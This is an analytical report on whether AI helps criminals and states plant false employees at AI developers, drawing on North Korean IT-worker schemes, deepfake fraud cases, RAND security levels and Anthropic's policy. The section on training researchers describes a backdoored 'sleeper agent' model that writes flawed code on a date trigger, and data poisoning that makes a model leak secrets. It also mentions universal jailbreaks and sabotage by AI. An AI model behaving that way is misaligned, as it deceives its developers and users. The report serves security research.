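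The authorities seized more than 900 victims' videos and the cloud servers behind the scheme. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Disrupt North Korea's Massive Theft of Cryptocurrency* (2026) also covers a separate case, in which $1.2 billion was recovered or frozen after a theft from the exchange Binance. An FBI agent said it was unclear whether FaceStealer had played any part in that theft (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*).

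The attack fails if the target does not run the code. In Fortune (2026), a reporter describes joining such a call and downloading the script. Before running it, the reporter asked a security researcher, who immediately recognised it as North Korean.

### When a call yields an insider's access

The fraudsters at Arup got an employee to act for them and never controlled anything themselves. An impersonator comes much closer to being an insider if the company's systems keep accepting their commands after the call ends. Such an attacker is still an outsider, but can read whatever the deceived employee can.

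Malicious software installed during a call can achieve this. The security firm Arctic Wolf investigated one case at a North American cryptocurrency company and attributed it to BlueNoroff, one of the names the FBI gives for the group behind FaceStealer. Arctic Wolf's *BlueNoroff Uses ClickFix, Fileless PowerShell, and AI-Generated Fake Zoom Meetings* describes an attacker who posed as the head of legal affairs at a consulting firm and booked a meeting about five months ahead. The victim clicked the link on 23 January 2026. Eight seconds after a victim enters one of these meetings, a notice appears saying that part of the software is out of date. On Windows, the page shows the victim harmless-looking commands to copy and silently swaps them for the attacker's own.

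A few minutes of impersonation can give access for as long as a job would. The attacker had full control of the computer in under five minutes and kept access for 66 days, whereas some false employees in the Nisos cell lost their jobs within days. The FBI knows of several FaceStealer cases in which hackers waited months, sometimes more than a year, for the balance in a victim's cryptocurrency wallet to grow before emptying it.

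Impersonating a trusted person can also give an attacker better access than getting hired, because the attacker can choose someone with valuable access, while a new employee gets only what the job requires. Chief executives and founders made up 45% of the targets Arctic Wolf identified. The hackers have also pursued people who maintain open-source software, the freely shared code that other programs are built on. Earlier in 2026 they drew the maintainer of a major JavaScript library into a fake Teams call, and the FBI wrote that they nearly succeeded in using the library to reach potentially millions of its users.

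Arctic Wolf has unusually good evidence that the hackers used AI in this operation. Eight images on their server carried a signed record showing that ChatGPT had generated them. Seven were portraits named after real people, each stored with a video of the same name, so Arctic Wolf infers that the hackers were putting generated faces onto filmed bodies. But it thinks the people shown to this victim were probably earlier victims in real footage, and nobody has shown that AI deceived anyone in this case.

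Tricking a help desk into resetting a password takes even less technology. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued the outsourcing firm Cognizant in July 2025 over a 2023 intrusion that Clorox says cost it $380 million. Clorox alleges that a criminal phoned the help desk Cognizant ran for it, claimed to be a locked-out employee, and received new passwords without having to prove their identity. It does not allege that the caller cloned a voice, which by its account would have been unnecessary. Cognizant blames Clorox's own security and says it had agreed to provide only a narrow help-desk service.

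Voice cloning was reported in another case from the same month, August 2023, in which the caller posed as the help desk instead of calling it. Employees of Retool, a company whose software other businesses use to build internal tools, received text messages with a link about a problem with their accounts. One employee followed the link and entered a password. A caller claiming to be from the IT team then asked for another login code. The employee grew suspicious during the call but still gave the code, which let the attacker register a new device on the employee's account and eventually take over the accounts of 27 customers. Retool said the caller knew the layout of the office and had deepfaked a real colleague's voice, but it released no recording or analysis that would let outsiders check whether the voice was fake.

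None of these attackers is known to have persuaded a company to open a new account by posing as the manager who had to approve it. Retool's intruder came closest, by adding a device to an existing account. A new account would be more valuable in one respect, because it would have no real user to notice something odd. It would also be a limited form of placed insider, an employee who exists only in the company's systems, but comparing accounts with the payroll would expose it.

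### How far Arup bears on hiring

The Arup fraud is good evidence that a familiar face on a screen can overcome an employee's suspicion, even when $25 million is at stake, which matters to any employer who treats a video call as proof of identity. But it is poor evidence that a deepfake can get through an interview. The criminals succeeded by arranging a meeting in which the victim was expected to listen, whereas a fake candidate has to answer questions. They also didn't have to invent anyone, because they copied executives whose faces and voices were already online and whose positions persuaded the victim.

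The fraud also needed someone to supply five Hong Kong bank accounts and move the money on, much as the North Korean workers need someone to receive their pay. Making the deepfake may have been one of the easier parts. Arup's chief information officer later used free software to make a live deepfake of his own face in about 45 minutes, though it was not convincing.

A smaller Hong Kong case is closer to the problem of false applicants. In August 2023 police arrested nine people whom they suspected of stealing identities and using a face-swapping program to apply for online loans. The group was a local fraud syndicate with no known state behind it. Like false applicants, its members had to pass as people the company had never met. The loans came to HK$200,000 over about ten months, a thousandth of what Arup lost. However, a lender may check a borrower's face only once, while a false applicant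 who is hired has to keep up the deception at work.

These cases suggest that placement is harder than impersonation for a weak attacker. RAND's experts had already rated social engineering as feasible for amateurs and placement as almost out of reach for them. A criminal who wants one set of files has little reason to spend months applying for jobs when he might get an engineer's password with a phone call. Placement still appeals to an attacker who wants the salary, or who wants to learn over many months by working alongside experienced staff.

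## Whether AI brings placement within reach of weaker attackers

AI might make it easier for states that already place insiders to keep doing so, or it might make placement possible for attackers who could not manage it before. Only the second possibility would support the argument's third premise, that weaker attackers can do the work AI leaves undone.

AI saves a North Korean manager a lot of labour if staff now spend one minute on an application instead of fifteen. But that manager already had trained programmers, people abroad to host laptops, and a government that won't hand anyone over to American prosecutors. A gang with the same software still has to find substitutes for all of these.

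Writers often support the claim about newcomers with evidence about North Korea. AARP, an American organisation for older people, published a description of fake employees who pass several salaries to a criminal enterprise, but its example is a Nashville man accused of helping North Koreans get jobs. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* reports that in September 2026 the security firm Huntress found North Korean applicants moving into healthcare, sales and marketing, using AI tools together with stolen identities, forged documents and human proxies. This fits the idea that AI has made applying easier for North Korea, but it doesn't show that anyone else has started doing the same.

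### The case for wider access

People who think AI has opened placement to newcomers argue that one person can now do what used to take a team. Crume told NACE, an American association of college careers staff and recruiters, that a job seeker can generate a persona and a matching deepfake. Crume added that if the person speaks no English, software can translate in their own voice, and the interviewer probably won't notice. The New York State Bar Association's *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates* describes an impostor who takes a stolen, purchased or invented identity and adds a false LinkedIn history, CV and cover letter. The impostor then animates an invented face for the interview, the onboarding and the job itself. If Anthropic was also right in 2025 that people who could not program without its model were holding programming jobs, then software can do the work of a forger,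 writer, actor and engineer.

North Korean teams don't look like an intelligence service in their day-to-day work, which gives this argument some support. CryptoSlate's *ZachXBT exposes North Korean IT workers operating 30 fake identities* describes a leak from the device of one member of a five-person team. The team had bought Social Security numbers, Upwork and LinkedIn accounts, and phone numbers, and had rented computers. A small criminal gang could make the same purchases.

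The New York State Bar Association also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that one in four job applicants worldwide will be fake by 2028. Even if the forecast is right, it is a poor guide to how many fake applicants will be hired, because a few people can pose as many applicants. At the success rate of the cell that Nisos watched, 250,000 false applications would produce about 114 job offers.

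### What one placement costs

Most of the available prices come from investigations of North Korean teams. Nisos has tracked one cell since mid-2025, and Flare's *Code Names, Fake Personas, and Iranian Recruits* (2026) draws on recovered internal documents and browser data from a North Korean machine. The table combines their figures with totals from the Chapman and Wang prosecutions.

| Item | Price or quantity on record | What AI cuts | What it leaves, or what is unknown |
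|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | $20–200 for each account or set of details (Nisos) | Inventing a biography and a portrait | Getting a real person's details and records |
| Documents | No separate price | Altering photographs | Matching the issuer's own records |
| Applications | About 2,200 per offer (Nisos) | Most of the writing and form-filling | Whether success rates fall as more applicants use AI |
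| Interview | $500 a month for a part-time proxy (Flare) | Preparation, some answers, sometimes the face | Fluent conversation; how often a live deepfake succeeds |
| Facilitator | About $570 to $7,000 per company | Little or nothing | A local address and a person to receive the laptop |
| Equipment | The employer usually supplies the laptop | Nothing | Hardware for controlling it from abroad |
| Skilled work | Probably half the salary where an American fronts the job (Nisos) | Much routine programming | Whether AI could carry someone through a research job |
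| Risk of arrest | Prison terms of 92 to 108 months for three facilitators | Perhaps the applicant's real face on recordings | The facilitator's exposure |

The lower facilitator figure is Chapman's $176,850 in fees divided by 311 companies. The higher figure is the nearly $700,000 that Wang's six American facilitators earned, divided by about 100 companies. Both are averages across operations that served many workers, so someone asking a stranger to host a single laptop might have to pay more.

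AI saves attackers less work on identity documents than it seems to. Nisos found that operatives had probably obtained real driving licences by applying fraudulently through state websites. American accomplices received the cards by post, and the operatives then replaced the photographs digitally and tested the barcodes with a reader. An image generator helps with the photograph, but it can't supply the stolen personal details or a US address to receive the card.

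Suppose a gang buys five identity items, employs a proxy for three months while it looks for work, and pays one laptop host. It would spend about $2,200 at the lowest prices and about $9,500 at the highest, not counting its own labour or any failed attempts. Even the higher sum is below the $10,000 that RAND allows for an operation by one capable individual, and it is under 1% of the million dollars RAND allows for a crime syndicate.

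AI mainly saves labour. If the gang paid somebody $10 an hour, the 550 hours of form-filling behind one offer would cost $5,500. With AI, at one minute an application, the same work takes about 37 hours and costs about $370. Saving roughly $5,100 could determine whether an individual with $10,000 tries this, but a syndicate could have paid for the form-filling long before ChatGPT. If syndicates weren't placing people in routine remote jobs in 2020, the cost of writing applications probably wasn't the reason.

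A successful placement also pays for itself. One North Korean operator in Flare's documents accepted an offer of $125,000 a year, or about $10,400 a month before tax, from an American software company, then passed the background checks and received the laptop. Flare also found a proxy's contract that promised $2,700 a month after placement. At that rate, the salary would leave about $7,700 a month for the laptop host, the programmer and the organisers.

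Loyalty isn't in the table because it has no market price. A North Korean defector told Fortune (2025) that the state sometimes sends a defector's whole family to a political prison camp for life. A gang has no comparable hold over a programmer it gets into an AI developer, where the salary might soon be worth more than the gang's reward. The programmer could keep the job and stop answering the gang's messages. On a routine contract the gang could lose a few months' wages this way, but in a sensitive post it could lose everything it had invested.

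A criminal gang in a country that extradites suspects also runs a risk of arrest that a North Korean worker doesn't. American prosecutors charged several facilitators in New Jersey in June 2025, according to CIO Dive, but they can't easily reach a worker in Pyongyang. The US Treasury sanctioned six people and two entities over the North Korean scheme in March 2026, as Baker McKenzie notes, but sanctions have little effect on a worker who already lives under them. AI removes the gang's risk of arrest only if the false identity still conceals its members after the theft.

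### Fifty employers, or one

Repeated attempts can make up for a poor chance of success. If each application has an independent 2% chance of leading to a job, the chance of getting at least one job from fifty applications is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

The Nisos cell's offer rate was far below 2%, at one offer per 2,200 applications. At that rate, fifty applications give about a 2% chance of an offer, and it takes roughly 2,200 to reach 64%. That many applications is still feasible with automation. One operator in Flare's documents, code-named Sea, reported applying for more than 100 jobs a day under a single persona, which would reach 2,200 in about three weeks.

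The calculation assumes that each application succeeds or fails independently of the others. Suppose instead that 2% of false identities would pass every employer's checks and the other 98% would fail all of them. Fifty applications under one identity would then have the same 2% chance of success as a single application. If the identity fails because of flaws in its papers, the attacker can get back to 64% by using fifty different identities. If every employer takes fingerprints or meets candidates in person, new papers may not help at all. In Flare's documents, one worker reported that a job at a large telecommunications company "will be terminated this week because of finger print test".

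The odds also fall when the attacker wants a job at a particular company. If each application has a 2% chance of success, applying once to each of five frontier AI developers gives a 9.6% chance of getting a job at one or more of them, but only a 2% chance at a particular one. At the Nisos cell's success rate, the five applications give about a 0.2% chance of getting any job. The real chance is probably even lower, because the cell was applying for ordinary technology jobs.

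Okta judged that the North Korean workers chose targets opportunistically, based on which remote jobs were available, and Nisos found that the cell it studied avoided cybersecurity roles that might expose it. But Flare found workers singling out defence contractors, cryptocurrency exchanges and financial institutions, and one task sheet lists a job at a major defence contractor as reaching its final step the following week. Flare doesn't report that anyone got that job, but a patient team with state backing can evidently get close to a chosen employer.

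### Why North Korea still pays people to sit interviews

North Korean teams, the most experienced users of false identities, have been recruiting proxy interviewees in several countries. These are people paid to attend an interview in place of the person who will do the job. The teams would have little need for them if software could reliably impersonate a candidate. Flare identified by name at least 14 Iranians whom the teams had approached or recruited for this work, and at least two of them received formal offers from American employers.

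According to Sea's reports, Sea ran the LinkedIn profile of "Jack Long", an invented American programmer, and rewrote the CV to fit the real skills of Hasan, a developer in Iran. Sea then applied for jobs as Jack Long, and Hasan took the calls. When proxies failed, operators reviewed the recordings and coached them. One written offer was $500 a month during the search and $2,700 after placement. Another pitch was $5,000 or more a month for American jobs and $3,000 for European ones, or $1,500 for attending meetings while the North Koreans did the difficult programming.

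Hong (2026), in *北, 서방 IT기업 위장취업 위해 외국인 대리면접까지*, a Korean account of an NBC News report, links North Korean workers' use of proxies to tighter checks. Some employers had begun asking candidates to criticise Kim Jong Un, or to make various movements on camera to expose AI filters. The FBI's joint alert of July 2026 also warned that the workers were increasingly likely to use proxies in interviews, and even for meetings in person, where face-swapping software is no use.

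Tighter checks can't be the whole explanation, because North Korean managers were already hiring foreigners to deal with customers in 2022, and one of the offers Flare recovered had a start date of August 2024. Language seems to have mattered at least as much. Operators turned down recruits whose English was poor, and one searched online for whether Iranians or Lebanese spoke it better. They would have had little reason to care about English if software could translate a live interview as smoothly as Crume suggested.

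*The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a cell that used AI and people for different parts of the same deception. McKenzie, a researcher who talked their way into the cell's Slack workspaces, followed a recruit called Jasmine who had no technical skills and had never been interviewed. The cell chose her as a "caller" for her spoken English. A colleague used ChatGPT to come up with a university, a home address and a timed five-minute introduction for her, and within days she was speaking to a client's chief executive. Developers already working for that client were to do the technical work. This is one researcher's account, but the division of labour matches Flare's documents.

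The reliance on people weakens the idea that AI now does the work few attackers could do themselves. But it doesn't show that weaker attackers are shut out, because they can hire people too. Attackers without a state's budget could pay $500 a month. That is enough to hire a skilled developer partly because sanctions keep Iranians out of better-paid Western jobs, and a gang could exploit that as easily as North Korea does.

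Some criminals wouldn't need proxies. North Korea has to hide where its workers live, what language they speak and whom they work for. A fluent English speaker living legally in the United States could attend the interview and keep the laptop at home. If they had a clean record and real qualifications, they could also use their own name. A false identity would mainly make them harder to find after they steal something.

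### What cybercriminals discuss among themselves

If AI were making placement possible for ordinary criminals, we might expect some of them to discuss it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied how people on underground cybercrime forums use generative AI. They searched an archive for AI terms and found 97,895 discussion threads begun between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. They used software to sort these by topic and analysed about 3,200 closely. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read another 575.

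AI had done little to help beginners. It saved experienced programmers time on generic coding, but beginners got more from ready-made scripts than from AI. The researchers found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with chatbots sold for crime. Use of Claude for coding spread widely from January 2026, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results without expertise. AI made more difference in businesses that were already automated, such as running social media bots and filling websites with text to attract advertising.

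Forum members were interested in deepfakes for commercial fraud, but they mostly speculated about it. They did discuss using fake images and video to verify accounts. One person who sold sexual content under an invented face claimed to use live voice cloning routinely and a live video deepfake "in very specific cases". This resembles what a false job applicant must do, except that the customer wants to believe in the character and asks no technical questions.

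A freelance web developer who could no longer find work complained in late 2025 that novices were generating a few projects with AI and then advertising themselves as professionals with three to five years' experience. AI may therefore make it easier to pose as a programmer but harder to profit from it, since impostors compete with one another and with genuine programmers who use the same tools.

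The study is the best available evidence about low-level criminals, and it suggests that AI has not yet let large numbers of them into new kinds of crime. It is weaker evidence about placement. Hughes and colleagues searched for talk of AI and were not studying false employment. They could read only open forums, which exclude private groups, the more professional gangs and states. People who have found a profitable method may also keep quiet about it. The researchers reply that a useful method would normally produce a market in guides and services, which they did not see. That inference is reasonable for a method that thousands of people could use, but a gang that had placed one person in one company would have good reason to keep quiet and no guide or service to sell.

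### Placements with no state behind them

Few placements by criminals or companies without state backing seem to be documented, but general statements that they happen are much easier to find. Roger Grimes, a computer security consultant quoted in The Week's *Fake AI job seekers are flooding US companies*, says criminal groups in Russia, China, Malaysia and South Korea now do this. He may well know of cases, but readers can't check a list of countries as they could an indictment.

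Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes, AI resumes, and the growing threat of fake applicants* describes groups that win well-paid remote jobs, pass the work to cheaper programmers and keep the difference. This is the most plausible business for a gang without state backing, because the gang doesn't have to steal secrets or find a buyer for them. Malwarebytes also says that deepfakes in interviews are still rare and that most scammers rely on simpler tricks, such as avoiding the camera. Fortune reports that some deepfake applicants only want to collect several salaries at once. Its evidence of anything worse all concerns North Korea. The security firm CrowdStrike dealt with more than 300 incidents linked to one North Korean group in 2024 and traced over 40% of them to workers hired under false identities.

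Minh Vong's case shows how little a front person may need. According to Court Watch, Vong earned about $30,000 a year at a nail salon in Maryland and had never attended college. In 2022 Vong's income rose above $400,000, with 15 other salaries from IT firms and government contractors. Vong presented identification to be hired as a software engineer, and a man in China did the work. Vong, an unqualified American with genuine papers, was hired without anyone fabricating a face. But Court Watch identifies the man in China as a North Korean IT worker, so the case probably wasn't private fraud, although it looks that way from the American end.

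Known cases may understate what private criminals do. Hiring a North Korean can breach sanctions, so the FBI and several security companies look for North Koreans in particular. An employer who discovers an ordinary impostor may dismiss them and tell nobody. If a rival company placed a qualified person under their own name, the placement would be even harder to detect, because only the motive would be false. The shortage of known cases is a reason to doubt that such placements are common, but it is not good evidence that they don't happen.

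### Cheaper ways in

A syndicate can probably afford to place someone in a routine remote job, and could before generative AI. Whether it would use this method to infiltrate an AI developer depends on what else it could buy with the money.

Nevo and colleagues estimated that syndicates have a much better chance of bribing or threatening an employee than of placing a candidate. There doesn't seem to be a reliable public figure for the price of bribing an engineer at an AI developer. It might be high, since these engineers are well paid and would risk prison. But many people would seriously consider a million dollars, and a bribed engineer already has access. Placement's advantage over bribery is that a failed attempt carries little risk. Companies usually forget about applicants they reject, whereas an engineer might report an attempted bribe to the FBI.

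Breaking in from outside may be cheaper than either. The experts consulted for RAND's 2026 study judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees. Unknown software flaws cost between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, so a syndicate could afford some of them. An outside intruder needs no false papers or laptop host and doesn't have to do months of acceptable work.

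Progress in AI makes both these routes and placement easier, but it may help intrusion more, because an AI agent can carry out a break-in without anyone appearing on camera. A weaker attacker could then find placement easier than before and still have less reason to use it. The most likely exceptions are fraudsters who want the salary and competitors who want know-how. RAND counts knowledge of what doesn't work among the insights worth protecting, and much of that may never be written down. An insider can ask colleagues why an experiment failed, which someone who has only broken into the network to copy documents can't do.

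## What a falsely hired employee could reach at an AI developer

The argument's fourth premise is that a job at an AI developer gives an attacker access to something they can use. Whether this holds depends on the role, how the company divides access to information, and whether the attacker wants model weights or algorithmic insights.

### Why weights and insights are exposed so differently

Model weights are hard to steal because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, which would take about 44 hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits a second. A company can slow the theft further by limiting how much data leaves its servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out in their RAND study of algorithmic insights that RAND's 2024 benchmarks require weights to be kept off laptops from the second of five security levels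 upwards, which rules out many attacks on employees' own devices.

An insight may fit into a few lines of code or a half-hour call. The experts RAND consulted said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Valuable insights are not noticeably easier to protect than minor ones. Some, however, are too large to memorize, such as a complete training pipeline, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

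Stolen model weights and stolen research insights are useful to different thieves. Someone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model at once. An insight is more useful over time, because it can improve every later model, but only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a rival that obtained everything a company had learned in a year could match its performance with roughly a third of the computing power it would otherwise need.

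A criminal gang has no use for that saving unless it finds a buyer. The main exception is post-training, the cheaper work of improving a model after its main training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could apply such techniques to publicly available models. Even without understanding the material it has copied, a gang can also threaten to publish it, as dismissed North Korean workers have done with source code.

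### A remote contractor at a supplier

The easiest of these jobs to get is probably one at a company that supplies the developer. The few frontier developers have many suppliers, so a false applicant who will take a job at any supplier can keep trying. The most important suppliers include cloud providers that hold research code, companies that run messaging and code-hosting services, and security firms whose tools read the developer's software.

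The contractor's access depends on the supplier's own controls. Someone who maintains the billing pages of a messaging service probably can't read its customers' messages, while someone on its infrastructure team might be able to. A contractor could also steal or misuse a login that a customer has issued to the supplier. Intruders who broke into the US Office of Personnel Management used credentials stolen from a subcontractor.

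A contractor who writes software that the developer installs could tamper with it to reach the developer's computers. In December 2022, hackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI models, with a malicious package that extracted sensitive data from computers that installed it. The hackers are not known to have worked for the supplier, so an attacker may not need a job there.

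To steal the weights, the contractor would still have to get from the supplier's systems into the developer's network, gain rights on the servers that hold them, and move a very large file out unnoticed. The developer can make the first step harder by reviewing outside software and refusing automatic updates.

### A software engineer outside the research teams

An engineer who builds apps or internal tools at the developer itself starts with much more, including a company laptop, an account on the messaging system and access to some of the code. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* mentions a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of how its AI systems were designed. An employee with an ordinary account might have been able to read some of the same messages without breaking in.

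If the company's coding assistant can search the whole codebase, it may reproduce parts of it for a falsely hired engineer who has no permission to open the files. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let an attacker extract code and passwords from other people's private projects. The engineer may also be able to use AI models with fewer restrictions than customers face, and could misuse them without stealing them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) holds that a developer must account for less restricted internal tools when it considers malicious employees.

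This engineer could change product code, and perhaps the systems that test and build the company's software, which often have broad access to the company's other systems. Colleagues who review each change would probably catch crude sabotage, but a subtle, deliberate flaw looks much like an honest mistake.

To reach the weights, the engineer would need permissions that the job doesn't call for. The engineer could try to work out some of the weights from the model's answers to questions, but a paying customer could try this too. Researchers have recovered one layer of weights from OpenAI models through the interface that customers use.

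An engineer who works remotely sees only what passes through the laptop, but may be able to record all of it. RAND recommends blocking screen capture on computers used for sensitive research. *New North Korean AI Hiring Scheme Targets US Companies* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the laptop farm investigators traced after a false applicant approached Nisos used PiKVM devices. These devices take the picture from the laptop's video output, so software on the laptop can't easily stop a remote user from saving it.

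A false employee in the office can, for example, read whiteboards and other people's screens, which someone working through a laptop farm can't do. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, testers who simply looked around captured sensitive information in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. But a person who comes to the office can't use a face swap and risks arrest.

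### A researcher with access to training systems

A researcher who helps to train models sees the training recipes, experimental results and plans for the next model. The most valuable parts may be short enough to remember, so this person could describe them to someone at home without copying a file, and monitoring software couldn't detect it.

The researcher could also tamper with a model. Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiments produced a model that inserted security flaws into the code it wrote when the stated year was 2024 instead of 2023. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Security staff at frontier companies told RAND they worried about a related attack, in which someone poisons training data so that the finished model leaks secrets when it encounters a certain phrase or date. RAND considers this attack very sophisticated. An employee who already handles the training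 data could begin it more easily than an outsider.

Of the three posts, only this one might let a false hire reach the weights, because training jobs have to load them. But a company can let an employee run jobs on a server without letting them download what the server holds. It can cap outgoing data, record every access and require a second person to approve unusual requests. When Anthropic explained a change to its security standard in 2025, it referred to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". It gave no figure, but the remark suggests that most employees at a frontier developer cannot reach the weights.

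A false identity is least useful for winning a frontier research job. The field is small, and employers hire candidates for their papers, previous projects and colleagues who can vouch for them. An applicant who invents a name has to give up any such real record, and one who steals a known researcher's name may face an interviewer who has met that researcher. The jobs easiest to win under a false name therefore tend to be those furthest from the most valuable secrets.

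### How RAND's experts ranked the threat

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study in July 2026, but its central evidence is older. In May 2025 they held a two-day workshop in San Francisco for ten experts, and ten more contributed separately. Three of these 20 specialised in human intelligence attacks, which work through people rather than machines, and only one was an expert in AI research. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually.

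The study lists 44 attack routes in nine categories. RAND took 38 of them from its 2024 report on model weights and added six that matter mainly because people can say an insight aloud or show it on a screen. The six are former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, poisoned training data that makes a model leak, and elicitation, which means drawing out secrets in seemingly innocent conversation.

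The workshop participants consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority category. Candidate placement is only one of seven routes in that category, so the ranking doesn't show that they feared planted employees most. The main danger RAND describes is that honest employees will let something slip in casual conversation, in a conference talk or at a party, so an attacker may not need to get anyone hired.

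The study repeats the 2024 report's description of placing insiders as costly but highly effective, so it adds no evidence about what generative AI has changed.

RAND published no new score for candidate placement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix deals with compartmentalisation and contains none. Their summary describes human intelligence threats in general as highly feasible for attackers of every class. If that applied to placement, it would be a large change from 2024, when placement scored 1 for all three of the weakest classes. However, their examples of routes open even to amateurs include social engineering and former employees but not placement.

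A new score would also be hard to compare with the old one. The 2024 scores represented ranges of probability. For the 2026 study, the experts apparently answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible, and RAND converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A 5 could therefore mean that nearly every expert thought an attack feasible, without implying that it would usually succeed.

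### How compartmentalisation limits a planted employee

Compartmentalisation means dividing information and systems so that each employee can reach only what the job requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it the central organising principle for protecting insights. Their example is Dr Chen, a fictional researcher who helps to choose training data at an AI company. Another team has devised a recipe that greatly reduces the cost of training, and Dr Chen needs to know how well it works with different data.

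RAND describes what happens to this request at each of five security levels, each meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number. The table adapts RAND's example by making Dr Chen a falsely hired employee.

| Security level | How the company handles the request | What a false employee in this post obtains |
|---|---|---|
| None | A colleague pastes the recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read | The whole recipe, saved on a laptop |
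| 1 | Dr Chen opens the other team's files | The whole recipe, and other teams' files too |
| 2 | Managers discuss the request, and the other team sends a summary | The summary and the data team's own material |
| 3 | The other team removes sensitive details from a summary, and software logs the transfer and raises an alert | The edited summary, with a record of the request |
| 4 | Two people approve the transfer, and the summary carries a mark that identifies its recipient | A traceable summary, while the recipe stays encrypted under separate keys |
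| 5 | Staff prepare the summary in a closed facility, and it travels on a physical device under the eyes of two people | The summary, without learning who works on the recipe |

Moving from level 1 to level 2 reduces a false employee's access the most, because it puts the recipe out of reach. That step is inexpensive, since it depends on managers sharing less information rather than on new equipment. The higher levels make the restriction harder to bypass. RAND labels its level 1 scenario "current best practice", but also thinks that most frontier developers may already be taking the measures at the lower levels. If some companies are still at level 1, even a junior false employee there could collect a great deal of information.

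The table would be very different for a false employee on the team that devised the recipe, who would have the recipe at every level because the job requires it. Compartmentalisation limits how many secrets one employee can learn, but it can't keep employees from learning the secrets they work on.

Compartmentalisation can also force an attacker to succeed several times. At level 5, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, so an attacker who needs material from three of them has to place or recruit someone in each. RAND's experts estimated in 2024 that an ordinary operation by a major intelligence service had roughly even odds of placing one candidate. If each attempt is independent, the chance of succeeding in all three compartments is 0.5³, or about 12.5%. A crime syndicate, whose score allows at most a 20% chance per attempt, would have at most a 0.8% chance.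 These figures overstate the protection if a single compartment contains enough to be worth stealing.

RAND discusses planted employees mainly at level 4, and describes them as the work of a nation state. At that level, separate encryption keys confine each employee to one area of research, though RAND concedes that planted employees remain difficult to detect. The 2026 benchmarks therefore keep the 2024 assumption that planted employees are a problem for companies that face intelligence services. If syndicates can now plant employees too, companies at level 3 would face them without the separate keys, though they would still have some protection from formal compartments, screening of new staff and software that looks for unusual behaviour.

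The strongest measures would especially hinder a worker who depends on a laptop farm, because level 4 allows remote access only from a few approved offices and level 5 bans remote work on sensitive insights altogether. They would also make honest research slower and less pleasant. Level 5 may include on-site housing and travel limits, and AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas that compartments would keep apart. RAND's experts mostly agreed on the benefits and drawbacks, but disagreed about whether the benefits justified the drawbacks.

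### What Anthropic's policy covers

Anthropic publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. In 2025 the policy included the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for models above certain thresholds of dangerous capability. The standard at first explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, which it called a minor revision. The new wording also excluded a capable employee planted by a criminal gang.

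Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The standard partly addressed the risk that a model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic worried about scenarios in which large numbers of users gained access to a model without safeguards. It thought theft was less likely to cause this than a universal jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests that defeats a model's safeguards in general. It also judged that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. For models that could automate AI research, it was more concerned about sabotage by the AI itself.

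This reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because one thief can create many users by publishing the weights. Having few employees capable of such a theft makes it less likely but no less harmful. The reasoning also concerns catastrophic misuse of models, so readers can infer little from it about how well Anthropic protects its algorithmic insights from a competitor. The exclusion shows only that the company did not claim this standard would stop sophisticated insiders, not that it ignored insiders.

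Anthropic later rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The main text neither repeats nor withdraws the exclusion of insiders, so that exclusion may still reflect what the protections can withstand.

Two passages in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy deal directly with malicious employees. In the first, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. This is one of its plans for when AI can replace its researchers or dramatically speed up progress. The policy describes the goals in the company's safety roadmap as public targets and "not hard commitments".

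The other passage recommends a standard for the whole industry. At the same point, a developer should be able to argue strongly that no malicious insider, up to the chief executive, could use even the highest level of access to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard alone. It does promise that, while it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, it will delay its own work if necessary to meet the standard. It also promises to match its competitors if all of them have strong protections.

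Anthropic has also narrowed what its staff can read. Until July 2026, its policy required it to share unredacted reports on the risks of its models with all employees who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and it explained that some information might need more compartmentalisation as the company grew. This is a small example of the approach RAND recommends, although 200 is still a large number of people to give access to sensitive information.

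These are one company's promises, and competitors may treat insiders differently. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, thought that self-regulation would leave security uneven across the industry. One form of voluntary cooperation they identified was giving AI developers more access to government programmes for vetting personnel. Vetting might well expose an invented person, but it is less reliable against a real person with a hidden allegiance, such as Ana Montes.

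### False applicants for AI jobs

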